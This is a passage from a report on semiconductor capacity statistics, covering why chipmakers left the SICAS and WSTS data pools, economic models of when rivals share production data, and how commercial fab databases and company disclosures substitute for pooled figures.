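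The low fees also make it unlikely that Intel left only because the data had little value to it. A company that sold both processors and flash memory would surely have found $26,000 worth of use in the world's most detailed chip sales data, unless membership had some other drawback, the obvious one being exposure of its own sales. But the SIA gave out the headline figures for free and distributors sold the rest, so Intel may have expected to get most of what it wanted without being a member. Both motives probably contributed, since a small worry is enough to make a firm leave a pool it gains little from. The gain from staying was even smaller at SICAS, though none of the Taiwanese firms gave this as a reason.

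Market concentration fits most of the cases. TSMC and UMC in foundry work, Intel and AMD in microprocessors, and Xilinx and Altera in programmable logic were all pairs that dominated a published category, and all either left or got the category changed. In contrast, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's working memory, yet all three were on the WSTS list in March 2026. A third large firm may make the difference, because a member that subtracts its own sales from the total is left with the combined sales of two rivals. But concentration doesn't explain Nanya's case or the timing of the other changes. Intel and AMD had dominated microprocessors for many years while reporting to WSTS, and McClean's argument about foundries would have applied in 2010 nearly as well as in 2011.

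Some exits triggered others. UMC said that it followed TSMC, and analysts believed that Intel followed AMD. In each case the two firms dominated their market, and no other firm followed Intel out of WSTS. That makes sense if firms mostly care about the categories they sell in. A maker of power transistors would have found its part of the WSTS tables much the same after Intel left. A pool that publishes only a single total, or a few broad ones, is less protected against one exit leading to others.

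TSMC gave trade secrecy as its reason, which is hard to separate from concentration, because an industry total exposes a firm's secrets only when the firm makes up much of that total. A foundry may also want to hide its capacity by node from the customers who buy it, since they could press for lower prices if they knew that the newest lines were partly idle. TSMC didn't say this, but it would fit the distinction the company drew between general utilization and detail by technology.

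If TSMC's stated reason was its real one, coarser categories might have kept it in SICAS. WSTS had hoped to satisfy Xilinx and Altera in much the same way. EE Times did not report what the SIA offered when it tried to bring TSMC back. Parties to a treaty on advanced chips would have much less room for this kind of compromise, because they would most need to know capacity at the newest nodes.

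## Economic models of when rivals share production data

Economists began to model information sharing between rivals in the early 1980s, more than a decade before SICAS collected its first figures. They asked whether firms that seek only their own profit and are not fixing prices would share what they know with each other. The answer depends mostly on what the information is about and who can see the result.

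Most of the models describe decisions made in stages in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers. Firms decide whether to share before they know what they will learn. Each then receives some private information, passes it on if it has agreed to, and chooses how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Economists call competition over quantity Cournot competition and competition over price Bertrand competition. In a chapter of *The Pros and Cons*, a 2006 conference volume from Sweden's competition authority, Xavier Vives suggests that long-run competition over capacity resembles competition over quantity, even where firms compete on price from day to day. Cournot competition is therefore a reasonable starting point for modeling fabs, which take years to build.

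### What a firm gains or loses by revealing

Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is a minus their total output, where a measures the strength of demand. The value of a is equally likely to be 120 or 80, and only firm 1 knows which. Each firm maximizes its profit by producing half the difference between a and its rival's output, and its profit is then the square of its own output.

If firm 1 doesn't share what it knows about demand, firm 2 plans for average demand and makes 33⅓ units. Firm 1 makes 43⅓ units when demand is strong and 23⅓ when it is weak, so its expected profit is about 1,211. If firm 1 shares what it knows, both firms make 40 units in the strong market and 26⅔ in the weak one. Firm 1's expected profit drops to about 1,156 because firm 2 now expands when the market is most valuable.

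Now suppose both firms know that the price will be 100 minus their total output, but only firm 1 knows its own cost per unit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 30. Firm 2 has no costs. If firm 1 doesn't reveal its cost, firm 2 produces about 38.3 units. If firm 1 reveals a low cost, firm 2 cuts back to 33.3, and if it reveals a high cost, firm 2 expands to 43.3. Firm 1 gains more from the cut than it loses from the expansion, so revealing its cost raises its expected profit from about 601 to 644.

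In both examples, firm 1's average output is the same whether or not it reveals its information. Since profit is the square of output, firm 1 earns more on average when its output varies more. Revealing demand narrows the gap between its high and low output from 20 units to 13.3, while revealing cost widens it from 15 to 20. *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* (Kirby 1988) proves that the same condition determines whether sharing is profitable in a market with any number of identical firms.

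A fab's capacity resembles the cost example more than the demand example, because capacity is specific to each firm and a full fab is like a plant whose cost of making another wafer is prohibitive. To illustrate, suppose firm 1 has no costs and is equally likely to have a capacity of 20 units or no capacity limit. Revealing its capacity then raises its expected profit from 922 to 956.

| What only firm 1 knows | Actual value | Profit if it keeps quiet | Profit if it reveals |
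|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Strong (120) | 1,878 | 1,600 |
| Demand | Weak (80) | 544 | 711 |
| Demand | Average of the two | 1,211 | 1,156 |
| Its own unit cost | 0 | 951 | 1,111 |
| Its own unit cost | 30 | 251 | 178 |
| Its own unit cost | Average of the two | 601 | 644 |
| Its own capacity | Ample | 988 | 1,111 |
| Its own capacity | 20 units | 857 | 800 |
| Its own capacity | Average of the two | 922 | 956 |

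The resemblance is imperfect because in the capacity example firm 1 gains 33 and firm 2 loses 24, a combined gain of only 9. Richter (2013) modeled production capacity as private information and found that sharing it raises firms' combined profits if demand is strong enough and lowers them otherwise.

Wafer starts are also a different kind of information from capacity. They follow orders, so any rival can learn something useful about demand from them. Each SICAS return included both figures, and a firm might have been glad to reveal one but preferred to hide the other.

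### Which assumptions reverse the result

Novshek and Sonnenschein (1982), in *Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release*, studied two firms facing uncertain demand and concluded that they would neither gain nor lose by sharing everything they knew. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, traced this result to the simplifying assumption that each firm expects its rival's data to match its own, which is accurate only if the data contain almost no error. When Clarke calculated the expectations exactly, the firms in an industry never all wanted to pool their demand data, though they were indifferent when the data were perfect or worthless. A firm with much poorer data than its rivals would gain from pooling, but the better-informed rivals would lose.

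Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, let each firm choose how completely to reveal its demand data, and still found only one equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm would want to change on its own), in which no firm shared. Models of uncertain costs, including Shapiro (1986) and Gal-Or (1986), gave the opposite result for firms that choose quantities.

Switching from quantities to prices reverses both results, as Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, set out:

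| Private information about | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Keep quiet | Share |
| The firm's own cost | Share | Keep quiet |

Raith (1996) brought nearly all of these models into one. As Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain, Raith separated two effects of telling rivals something. They learn about the profits of the firm that tells them, which on average helps that firm. They may also learn about their own profits, which hurts the firm that tells them if firms compete on quantity. In the cost example only the first effect is present, because firm 1's cost says nothing about firm 2's. In the demand example both are present and the harm is larger. (Vives's chapter for Konkurrensverket notes one exception to the general pattern, that of price-setting firms with uncertain costs.)

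The labels "demand" and "cost" can therefore mislead. If every fab faced the same uncertain price for a vital gas, that price would be a cost, but a firm that revealed it would be informing its rivals about their own business, as in the demand example.

Even demand data can be worth pooling if costs rise steeply enough. In Kirby's model, price falls by b for each extra unit sold, and it costs a firm d × x² to make x units, so a larger d means that each additional unit becomes more expensive faster. With n firms, each holding data of accuracy G on a scale from 0 to 1, pooling benefits everyone if

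d > (b ÷ 2) × (√(n × (1 + (n − 1) × G)) − 1)

With G at 0.5, d has to exceed 0.37b for two firms and 1.44b for five. If d is zero, the condition always fails, which is Clarke's result. Steeply rising costs make it expensive to produce the wrong amount, so better information is worth more to each firm, even if its rivals get it too.

Fabs plausibly have costs of this kind, since queues lengthen quickly as a fab fills up. Kirby named the Semiconductor Industry Association as one that pooled sales data, and suggested that dependence on expensive high-technology equipment might explain which industries did so. Kirby also acknowledged that nobody had tested the theory against evidence.

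*Capacity choice and duopoly incentives for information sharing* adds the decision to build. Two firms choose their capacities first and then decide whether to share what they will learn about demand. This extra stage can reverse the usual result, so that they share.

### Open totals and members-only totals

In 1984, Vives found that two quantity-setting firms could both profit from pooling demand data if their products were different enough. But in that model each firm received the pooled data whether or not it contributed, so each was better off withholding its own data and using the other's. Kirby modeled pooling in which only contributors saw the result, and found that whenever pooling benefited every firm, none wanted to drop out. In Kirby's survey of 64 trade associations, 24 exchanged information, and only 8 of those limited the results to participants.

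Vives (1990), in *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare*, assumed a market in which no single firm can affect the totals, to isolate the effect of the disclosure rule. Firms had an incentive to share their data only if the association limited publication to contributors. For example, if a report is worth 10 to each firm and contributing costs 1, a firm gets 9 by contributing and 10 by staying out when anyone can read the report. If only contributors can read it, a firm that contributes still gets 9, but one that stays out gets nothing.

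Free-riding isn't inevitable, though. *The Perils of Sharing Information in a Trade Association* models retailers that all buy from one manufacturer. The retailers share their forecasts under either rule as long as the manufacturer's price is fixed.

SICAS published its totals to everyone, whereas SEMI runs pools for suppliers of equipment, blank wafers and chemicals in which participants receive the final report in exchange for regular data. SEMI says most of these programs cover over 80 percent of the industry, which is more than McClean estimated for SICAS just before the Taiwanese firms left. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. SEMI's pools collect sales and shipments, which may be less sensitive than capacity. By McClean's estimates, SICAS also had similar coverage in the 1990s, when its totals were already public, so open publication can't have kept firms from joining. It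 may, however, have given them little reason to stay once they had another reason to leave.

A pool that keeps its results private can also work when only some firms join. Currarini and Feri studied firms whose data contain similar errors, for instance because they rely on the same forecasters. A small group that shares its data can then better predict what the firms outside will do, while those firms learn nothing. The gain grows with the number of firms outside, but it disappears if the group publishes its results.

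### Working out one firm's figure from a total

The models usually assume that members learn a pooled figure and nothing finer. In a small pool they can learn more by subtraction, which is called residual disclosure. Take a category in which members report 100 thousand wafer starts a week between them:

- With one member, the published total is that firm's figure, and anyone can read it.
- With two members, at 60 and 40, each subtracts its own number and has the other's exactly. Outsiders know only that the two add up to 100.
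- With five members, at 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8, the firm with 25 knows that its four rivals make 75 between them, but not how they divide it.

A total pooled from five firms can still reveal roughly what one of them reported. If the members report 82, 12, 3, 2 and 1, the published total is 100. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 12 and assume the remaining 88 all belongs to the largest, an estimate only about 7 percent too high. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background paper for competition authorities, warns that totals can still affect competition if they let firms infer precisely enough what their rivals are doing.

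Statistical offices use dominance rules to catch such cases. The simplest kind marks a total as unsafe if the largest one or two firms account for more than a set share of it. A related test, the p-percent rule, asks how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest, and marks the total as unsafe if

total − largest − second largest < p% of largest

With p at 10, the pool with a firm at 82 fails, because 6 is less than 8.2. The pool with a firm at 40 passes easily, because 35 is more than 4. Pools of one or two members always fail, because the left-hand side is zero. When a pool fails, an office can withhold the total or merge it with another category, as WSTS did for programmable logic.

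These rules apply to one total at a time, but readers can also compare totals across quarters. If the firm with 25 leaves the five-member pool and the others' figures don't change, the total drops from 100 to 75, which reveals the firm's approximate size. If several firms leave in the same quarter, readers see only the combined drop. That gives a firm a modest reason to leave alongside others, though nobody has shown that it influenced the Taiwanese firms.

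### How one exit can lead to others

A simple model shows how one firm's exit can expose the others. Suppose that a member stays only while its own wafers make up less than 41 percent of the published total. In the pool of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8, all five firms stay, since the largest has 40 percent. Then the largest leaves for an unrelated reason. The total falls to 60, and the firm with 25 now has 41.7 percent of it, so it leaves too. The firm with 15 then has 42.9 percent of what remains and also leaves. That raises the share of the firm with 12 to 60 percent, and once it leaves, the published total is just the smallest member's own output.

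If the members had tolerated a share of 45 percent instead of 41, only the largest firm would have left. With either limit, the pool would have looked the same in the quarter before that exit. A pool of ten equal members is much more stable, because one exit raises each remaining firm's share only from 10 to 11.1 percent. The aggregator can also stop the chain of exits by merging categories. If a neighboring category has 60 thousand wafers from other firms, merging the two after the first exit cuts the share of the firm with 25 thousand wafers to about 21 percent.

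The limit on how much exposure a firm will accept depends on what it would lose by leaving. A firm should put up with more exposure in a members-only pool, where leaving means losing access to the report, than in an open pool, where it loses only the contribution of its own figures to the total. UMC's stated reason for following TSMC out of SICAS closely matches this model's mechanism, although a firm's share of a total is only a rough measure of how exposed it feels.

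### Why an unaudited pool may receive false returns

Nearly all of these models assume that firms either tell the truth or say nothing. Ziv dropped that assumption in 1993 for firms with private information about their costs. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) explains that if rivals believed every announcement, each firm would claim the lowest possible cost, whatever its true cost, to look aggressive and make the others produce less. The rivals would expect this and ignore the announcements, so no information would pass between them.

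Firms face the same temptation when they report capacity. In the earlier example, a firm that can make only 20 units earns 800 if it admits this. If it claims ample capacity and its rival believes it, the rival makes 33.3 units instead of 40, and the firm earns 933. The model therefore predicts that commercial rivals would overstate their capacity. A firm whose output is limited by a treaty might instead want to understate its capacity, so even proof that SICAS's returns were honest would be weak evidence of how firms would behave under a treaty.

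Fines deter false reports only if someone audits the reports. The false claim gains the firm 133, so if an auditor checks one return in four and catches every false one it checks, the fine has to exceed 533 to make lying unprofitable. Goltsman and Pavlov relay Ziv's warning that contracts to punish false reports may themselves break antitrust law. Firms could instead prove their sincerity by spending more than a liar would find worthwhile, but that uses up some of the gain from sharing.

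A trade association may also find it hard to audit its members. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, a study of an American sugar refiners' association between the world wars, points out that an association has less power to audit its members than a company's head office has to audit its divisions. A fab's capacity also depends on the assumed product mix, so an audit would be of little use unless the pool first specified that mix.

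Where audits work, they can lead firms to disclose their capacity without any agreement. A firm with ample capacity would want to prove it, since that raises its profit from 988 to 1,111 in the example. Rivals would then assume that a silent firm has little capacity, so it would gain nothing by hiding it. Darrough notes that this reasoning fails if rivals can't tell whether the firm has any information to disclose. Darrough also concludes that a legal duty to disclose has the most effect where firms would otherwise commit to secrecy, and none where they would have disclosed anyway.

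Kirby thought it reasonable to assume honest reporting even without audits, partly because one firm's report has little effect on a large total. Goltsman and Pavlov showed how a third party can give firms an incentive to report honestly. In their example, price is 3 minus total output, and each of two firms has a unit cost of either 0 or 2. The firms report their costs privately to the third party, which makes an announcement only if both report high costs.

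Suppose each firm can make up to 0.9 units and has an 80 percent chance of low costs. A high-cost firm expects to earn 0.024 if it reports truthfully. If the firms announced their costs directly to each other, it could earn 0.047 by lying. If they report to the third party instead, it earns only 0.018 by lying, because a false report ensures that the third party stays silent, and the firm has to choose its output without knowing its rival's costs.

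SICAS's aggregator had no such means of discouraging false reports. A member that filed a false figure could subtract it from the published total and still learn its rivals' exact combined output.

### Applying the models to one company

These models can't settle why TSMC left SICAS. In Kirby's model, when costs rise steeply enough for pooling to be profitable, universal sharing and universal silence are both equilibria. Firms could move from one to the other without any change in their costs, their data or the market, so the model is compatible with both TSMC's membership in 2010 and its absence in 2011.

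Whether sharing data raises a firm's profits depends on how steeply its costs rise, how accurate its data are and how closely its fortunes follow its rivals', and an outsider can only guess at these. The models also leave out most of what a company's managers would discuss. They include rivals who respond by producing more or less, but not customers who use the figures to bargain for lower prices, or legal advice. Most of the modeled firms are identical and sell much the same product, whereas TSMC and Nanya were in quite different businesses.

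TSMC's behavior doesn't fit the examples neatly either. They imply that a foundry should be more willing to reveal its capacity than its utilization, because rivals can infer demand from utilization, but TSMC kept publishing both. Finding out why it withheld only the finer detail would require the company's internal records of the decision.

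## Fab databases and company disclosures as substitutes

Since SICAS closed, anyone who wants to know the industry's capacity has had to rely on databases that analysts compile and sell, and on what chipmakers tell their shareholders. Two databases' estimates for the same year and kind of fab can differ by 10 percent or more.

### How analysts build a fab database

SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026) is a spreadsheet with a row for each of more than 1,600 fabs, research lines and pilot lines. Each row has fields for the owner, address, products, wafer size, feature size, monthly capacity and date of SEMI's last update. The spreadsheet describes the quarter that has just ended. The World Fab Forecast has similar rows but covers twelve quarters, from 2025 to 2027, so a buyer can follow a plant from planning and construction to production or closure.

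The analysts build their totals from individual fabs, using public documents and questions to the companies. According to an older description of the Forecast, from when it covered just over 1,000 fabs, SEMI made as many as 50 inquiries a week and periodic visits. That is at most about 650 inquiries a quarter, fewer than one per fab, so many entries in any edition must come from public documents or from answers given in earlier quarters.

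A company may announce that a new fab will eventually process 50,000 wafers a month without saying how quickly it will reach that rate, so the analysts have to estimate its capacity in each quarter. They compare their estimates with SEMI's own statistics on equipment sales.

Plants that don't exist yet are harder to count. SEMI gives each of the 150 future lines in its latest Forecast a probability of reaching volume production, and a buyer who wants a single total has to decide how to use these probabilities. A planned line for 100,000 wafers a month with a probability of 60 percent could count as 100,000 if the buyer wants the most that could be built, as 60,000 if the buyer wants the average to expect, or as nothing.

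SEMI's price lists show that its intended customers include equipment and materials suppliers, chipmakers, chip designers, consultants, investors and government agencies. A year's subscription to World Fab Watch costs $6,250 for non-members and $3,950 for members. Chipmakers that subscribe can look up their rivals' individual fabs, which SICAS never allowed, but they see SEMI's estimates rather than figures reported by the rivals themselves.

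No chipmaker seems to have explained publicly why it answers SEMI's questions. SEMI's members supply the machines and materials that fabs buy, so a chipmaker with expansion plans benefits if its suppliers are ready for the order. A firm also can't keep itself out of the database by refusing to answer. TSMC could leave SICAS and take its wafers out of the total, but it is still on SEMI's list of tracked companies, and the analysts will enter figures for its fabs anyway. It may prefer to correct a bad estimate, at least when the correction suits it. Because analysts can fill in missing figures, a database can't collapse through one exit leading to another, as a pool like SICAS can, though it will get less accurate if firms stop answering.

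The OECD publishes its own figures only for whole economies, because it would lose the cooperation of the industry and the data vendors if it published more detail. It also warns that some firms, including Chinese chipmakers, have little incentive to be open about capacity and utilization while other governments are worried about excess capacity.

### Other vendors

IC Insights, the research firm whose president estimated SICAS's coverage, sold an annual report called Global Wafer Capacity. A press release for one edition, *Five Semiconductor Companies Hold 53% of Global Wafer Capacity* (2020), put Samsung's capacity in December 2019 at 2.9 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month, TSMC's at about 2.5 million, Micron's and SK Hynix's at about 1.8 million each, and Kioxia's at 1.4 million. TSMC had declined eight years earlier to have its wafers added into a world total, but an estimate of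 its capacity was now free to read. The full report, which sold for $4,890, broke the industry's capacity down by feature size and profiled the largest owners, so it offered some of the detail TSMC had called a trade secret.

Another firm, Knometa Research, has since sold reports under the same title. The Japanese report seller DRI says Knometa's database covers more than 400 fabs and combines a count of plants with estimates based on demand for chips. SEMI tracks about four times as many lines. Most of the difference is probably in small fabs, because capacity is concentrated. The OECD found that the 50 largest companies owned 82 percent of world capacity in September 2025.

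TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, follows utilization more closely. Its *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026), a three-page update that comes out every two weeks, projects 2026 and 2027 utilization for TSMC, UMC and two smaller Taiwanese foundries, Vanguard and PSMC.

The closest substitute for the SICAS tables is the Semiconductor Manufacturing Monitor, a quarterly publication that SEMI (2026) produces with TechInsights. It covers fab utilization, and capacity by region and product type, for the past two years and the coming quarter. Its analysts use public announcements, filings with US regulators and direct visits, and they typically check their findings with the chipmaker. But chipmakers do not have to confirm the figures, and those that do are commenting on an outside estimate rather than filing their own number under a common definition. The SICAS totals were free to outsiders, while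 the Monitor costs non-members $4,700 a year.

### Jewell's attempt to rebuild the series

In 2014 Bill Jewell tried to reconstruct the data SICAS had published by combining the ratio of wafer shipments to capacity at TSMC and UMC with the Federal Reserve's utilization rate for US semiconductor plants. According to SemiWiki, Jewell spent 27 years at Texas Instruments, chaired WSTS from 2003 to 2005 and was a founding member of SICAS's executive committee.

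The foundry ratio passed 100 percent in the second quarter of 2010 and again in the second and third quarters of 2014. Differences in timing, one of Jewell's explanations, can push the ratio above 100 percent. Suppose a foundry with capacity for 100 wafers a quarter starts 98 in each of two quarters, and customers postpone delivery of 6 from the first quarter to the second. The foundry ships 92 wafers and then 104, so the ratio rises from 92 to 104 percent while the fab runs at 98 percent in both quarters.

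A postponed delivery can raise one quarter's figure only by lowering another's, so two high quarters in a row suggest that how capacity is defined also contributed. A foundry can exceed its rated capacity for as long as its customers order simpler wafers than the rating assumes.

The US series moved differently. Its low was 64 percent in the first quarter of 2009, when the foundry ratio was 35, and in 2014 it was close to 70 percent while the foundry ratio was above 100. Jewell reasoned that the world rate lay between the two and estimated it at 70 to 80 percent in 2012 and over 80 percent in 2014. The 2014 estimate could hardly be more precise, because the two series were 30 points apart.

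Jewell called this a reasonable assumption, and the SICAS figures allow a partial test. In the first quarter of 2009, SICAS reported 55.6 percent for all semiconductors, which is between 35 and 64. In the last quarter of 2011, however, it reported 86.2 percent. The foundry ratio was then below 80, and the US rate was falling from 84 percent at the start of 2011 to below 70 at the start of 2012. The SICAS figure was therefore probably above both, even allowing for the Taiwanese firms missing from its data. This can happen because neither of Jewell's series includes the memory fabs of South Korea and Japan, which may be busy when foundries and American plants are not.

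The American half of the calculation is still easy to update, but the foundry half has become harder. YCharts' *US Capacity Utilization* (2026) shows the Federal Reserve's utilization rate at 70.2 percent in March 2026, down from 77.9 percent a year earlier.

### What chipmakers now tell investors

When Jewell was writing, TSMC published both shipments and capacity every quarter. It still reports shipments to the nearest thousand wafers. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists shipments of 3.961 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 15.022 million for the year, up from 12.910 million in 2024. For capacity, TSMC now states only, in its annual report, that the 2025 total exceeded 17 million. Its shipments that year were therefore at most about 88 percent of its capacity.

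An annual capacity figure is no substitute for a quarterly utilization rate. TSMC shipped 4.085 million wafers in the third quarter, which is 96 percent of a quarter of its annual capacity of 17 million, but it was adding capacity during the year, so outsiders don't know its actual capacity for that quarter. The company has tended to describe utilization in words rather than figures. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, attributed part of a rise in gross margin to higher utilization.

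TSMC splits its revenue by node. In the fourth quarter of 2025, its 3nm process brought in 28 percent of wafer revenue, 5nm 35 percent and 7nm 14 percent. Converting these shares into wafer counts requires prices, which TSMC negotiates privately. If a 3nm wafer sold for twice the company's average price, 14 percent of its wafers would have been 3nm, or about 555,000 in the quarter. At three times the average, the figure would be 9 percent, or about 370,000. The revenue split shows how TSMC's production is shifting between nodes, but it leaves the number of advanced wafers very uncertain.

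UMC (2025) reported utilization of 78 percent for the third quarter of 2025. On an investor call, UMC (2026) gave 79 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and 85 percent for the second. It shipped 1.13 million 12-inch equivalents in that second quarter, which implies a capacity of about 1.33 million wafers a quarter, assuming that UMC calculates its rate from shipments. By giving a percentage, UMC tells investors more about its overall utilization than TSMC does, even though it left SICAS for fear of being too visible. But one company-wide rate doesn't show whether UMC's idle lines are old or new.

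SMIC also publishes a company-wide utilization rate and its capacity in 8-inch equivalents, but these figures don't show the capacity or utilization of its most advanced lines. Samsung and SK Hynix are harder to compare with the foundries. Memory makers usually describe their output to investors by growth in bits shipped, which rises when a firm fits more bits on each wafer as well as when it starts more wafers. Samsung also runs both memory fabs and foundry lines, so even a precise company total would not show how many wafers it could process for outside customers.

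### How far the estimates agree

The World Fab Forecast has put world capacity for 2025 at 33.6 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month, according to SEMI. The latest edition forecasts growth of 5 percent in 2026 and 6 percent in 2027, which would bring the total to about 35 million and 37 million if SEMI hasn't changed its starting point. The table compares this with other estimates. Those marked "about" were calculated by dividing or multiplying figures the vendors published.

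| Source | What it counts | Date | Million 200mm equivalents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC Insights | Integrated circuits | December 2019 | about 19.5 |
| Knometa | Integrated circuits | End of 2021 | 21.6 |
| SEMI | All semiconductors | 2023 | 29.6 |
| SEMI | All semiconductors | 2025 | 33.6 |
| Yole Group | Unclear | 2025 | about 27 |
| SEMI | 300mm fabs | 2025 | about 20.4 |
| TechInsights | 300mm fabs | 2025 | more than 22.5 |

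The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because they cover the same year and the same wafer size. In June 2025 SEMI (2025) expected 300mm capacity to grow by 7 percent a year from the end of 2024 and reach 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028, which implies about 9.1 million for 2025. That is close to the 9.2 million that SEMI (2022) had forecast. But TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) gives a figure of more than 10 million for 2025, after a second year of double-digit growth.

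The two firms therefore disagree about the growth rate as well as the level. TechInsights may count pilot lines differently, or measure capacity at a different point in the year. The gap is about 0.9 million 300mm wafers a month, nearly as large as SEMI's estimate of 982,000 for the world's total capacity at 7nm and below in 2025. Most of the gap could lie in memory or older processes, but an analyst still could not detect a change in advanced capacity by subtracting one vendor's total from another's.

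Estimates of China's share of world capacity differ even more. SemiMedia's *Knometa* (2024) relays Knometa's estimate that mainland China had 19.1 percent at the end of 2023, behind South Korea and Taiwan. SEMI (2024) put China first, with 7.6 million of 29.6 million wafers a month, or 26 percent. Estimates for earlier years also differ. eeNews Europe's *Europe down to 7.2% of global chip production* reported 22.8 percent for 2020, using SEMI's data, while SemiMedia's *Knometa Research* (2022) reported 16 percent for the end of 2021.

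A gap this steady is more likely to come from definitions than from mistakes about particular fabs. Knometa counts only integrated circuits, while SEMI's total for 2023 included 4.1 million wafers a month of capacity for discretes. Without discretes, SEMI's total is 25.5 million. For China's share of that to be 19.1 percent, China would need to have 2.7 million of the 4.1 million, or two-thirds of the world's discrete capacity. China is by far the largest maker of discretes, but two-thirds is a lot, so there are probably other differences too.

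It is hard to tell what Yole Group's figures cover. Its report *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* (2026) puts world demand at 8.7 million 12-inch equivalents a month in 2025 and "global foundry utilization" at 73 percent, which implies a capacity of about 11.9 million. That is far too much for the foundries alone, so Yole seems to be using "foundry" for chip production in general. The implied capacity is still a fifth smaller than SEMI's total. If Yole's demand figure and SEMI's capacity figure are both right, the industry ran at about 58 percent of capacity rather than 73 percent.

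Differences in scope also affect how concentrated the industry appears. IC Insights reported that the top five companies held 53 percent of capacity at the end of 2019, while the OECD reports that the top ten held only about half in 2025. The OECD's wider count includes hundreds of small fabs that make discrete semiconductors. McClean presumably calculated SICAS's coverage as a percentage of IC Insights' capacity total, and the percentages might well have been lower if he had used the OECD's.

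Estimates by node are less reliable than any of these totals. The OECD compared the processes that Samsung's foundry business lists on its website with those in two databases, SEMI's World Fab Watch and TechInsights' 300mm Watch. The website listed eleven processes, SEMI five and TechInsights eight, and only 3nm and 28nm were on all three lists. TechInsights' database leaves out fabs for smaller wafers, where older processes tend to run, which could explain some of its omissions. SEMI's database covers every wafer size, so the same explanation doesn't apply, and it also listed 9nm and 11nm processes that the website did not.

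SEMI records one feature size per fab, often the smallest it can produce, while TechInsights gives a range of sizes with a rough share for each. If a fab can process 40,000 wafers a month, 10,000 of them at 40nm and the rest at 65nm and above, SEMI's method may count all 40,000 at 40nm. The OECD concludes that the data tend to overstate capacity at the smallest nodes.

Sorting capacity by chip type raises a related problem, because many fabs can make several types. The OECD counts a fab's full capacity under every type it can make. Adding up its six categories for China gives 17.8 million wafers a month, although SEMI (2024) forecast a total of only 10.1 million for the country in 2025. The OECD's database records no chip type for another 375 fabs, more than a quarter of its total.

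### Late entries, missed fabs and revisions

The OECD reports that database vendors have sometimes added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press wrote about them, and it thinks China's real capacity is probably higher than its own estimate. It cites a 2023 press report but doesn't name the fabs. They may be the plants that Huawei, according to press reports that year, was building under other firms' names.

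A database that depends on filings, company presentations and answers to questions can easily miss such cases, because a firm that wants to hide a fab will publish nothing about it and decline to answer. The press reports cover only fabs that were discovered, so they give only a lower limit on how many the vendors have missed.

SEMI raised its forecast of China's 2024 capacity from 8.6 million wafers a month in January 2024 to 8.85 million by June. Its implied world total stayed at about 31.5 million, so it must have lowered its estimates elsewhere by a similar amount. The increase for China could mean that SEMI discovered some fabs late, or that known fabs bought their machines faster than planned.

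Vendors also make the opposite error, listing fabs that companies never finish. Ams-OSRAM, a maker of lighting and sensor chips, began an expansion in Kulim, Malaysia, in 2022. Vendors at one point rated it highly likely to start up, but the company scaled the project back in 2024, and vendors no longer expect it to operate soon. The OECD found similar patterns for Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and Samsung's fabs in Pyeongtaek, South Korea.

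The vendors often revise their entries. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) tracks 424 fabs and lines, and its third-quarter edition changed the entries for 163 of them, or 38 percent, since the early June edition. It also added 14 and recorded one closure. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026), which covers an older and more settled part of the industry, had only 24 updates across 348 lines. An update can be as minor as a new construction date, and frequent changes are partly a sign of careful work. But an analyst who compares capacity in two editions has to separate changes at the fabs from changes in SEMI's information about them. SICAS's small revisions did not raise this problem because its figures came from the members' own records.

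A government that bought two databases would not get two independent measurements. The vendors read the same filings and probably call many of the same people, and SEMI and TechInsights publish the Monitor together. If a company overstates a fab's capacity in an investor presentation, both vendors are likely to copy the error, and their agreement will wrongly appear to confirm the figure.

### Checking against silicon and equipment

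Fabs can't start wafers they don't have, so sales of blank silicon wafers offer a check that doesn't depend on chipmakers' statements. SEMI (2026) reported worldwide shipments of 12,973 million square inches in 2025. A 200mm wafer has an area of about 48.7 square inches, which gives

12,973 million ÷ 48.7 ÷ 12 ≈ 22.2 million 200mm equivalents a month

That is 66 percent of SEMI's capacity figure. Fabs use some blank wafers to test their machines instead of making products, so actual utilization would have been lower. Using wafers from inventory could have raised it. Chipmakers had built up stocks of blank wafers, and SEMI (2026) described fabs as still using up theirs in the first quarter of 2026. If they had drawn a month's supply from stock over the whole of 2025, they could have started about 24 million wafers a month, or 72 percent of capacity.

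So SEMI's total can be right only if the world's fabs, leaving aside the small share that use other materials such as silicon carbide, ran at roughly 72 percent of capacity or less that year. That is possible, because demand for older chip types was weak and US plants were running at between 70 and 80 percent. But if the world's fabs ran at 80 percent, the same silicon would put capacity at no more than about 30 million, even with the extra month's supply. SEMI may be counting lines that owners have mothballed or not yet fully equipped.

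Silicon sales put an upper bound on wafer starts but not on capacity, because an idle fab buys no wafers. They are also too coarse to reveal a hidden plant. A secret fab that started 50,000 300mm wafers a month would use about half a percent of the world's silicon, in a year when shipments grew by 5.8 percent. The statistics come from a group of SEMI members, so they might omit a wafer maker outside the group.

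Equipment sales come closer to measuring capacity, because a fab needs the machines whether or not it uses them. SEMI publishes billings for seven regions and more than 22 types of equipment, so unusually large sales to a region with few known projects could point to missing fabs. But dollars are hard to convert into wafers. SEMI expects spending on fab equipment to grow by 29 percent in 2026 but capacity by only 5 percent, because much of the money goes into more complex processes and plants that will open later. SEMI's analysts also use the equipment data to calibrate their database, so agreement between the two would not independently confirm the database's figures.

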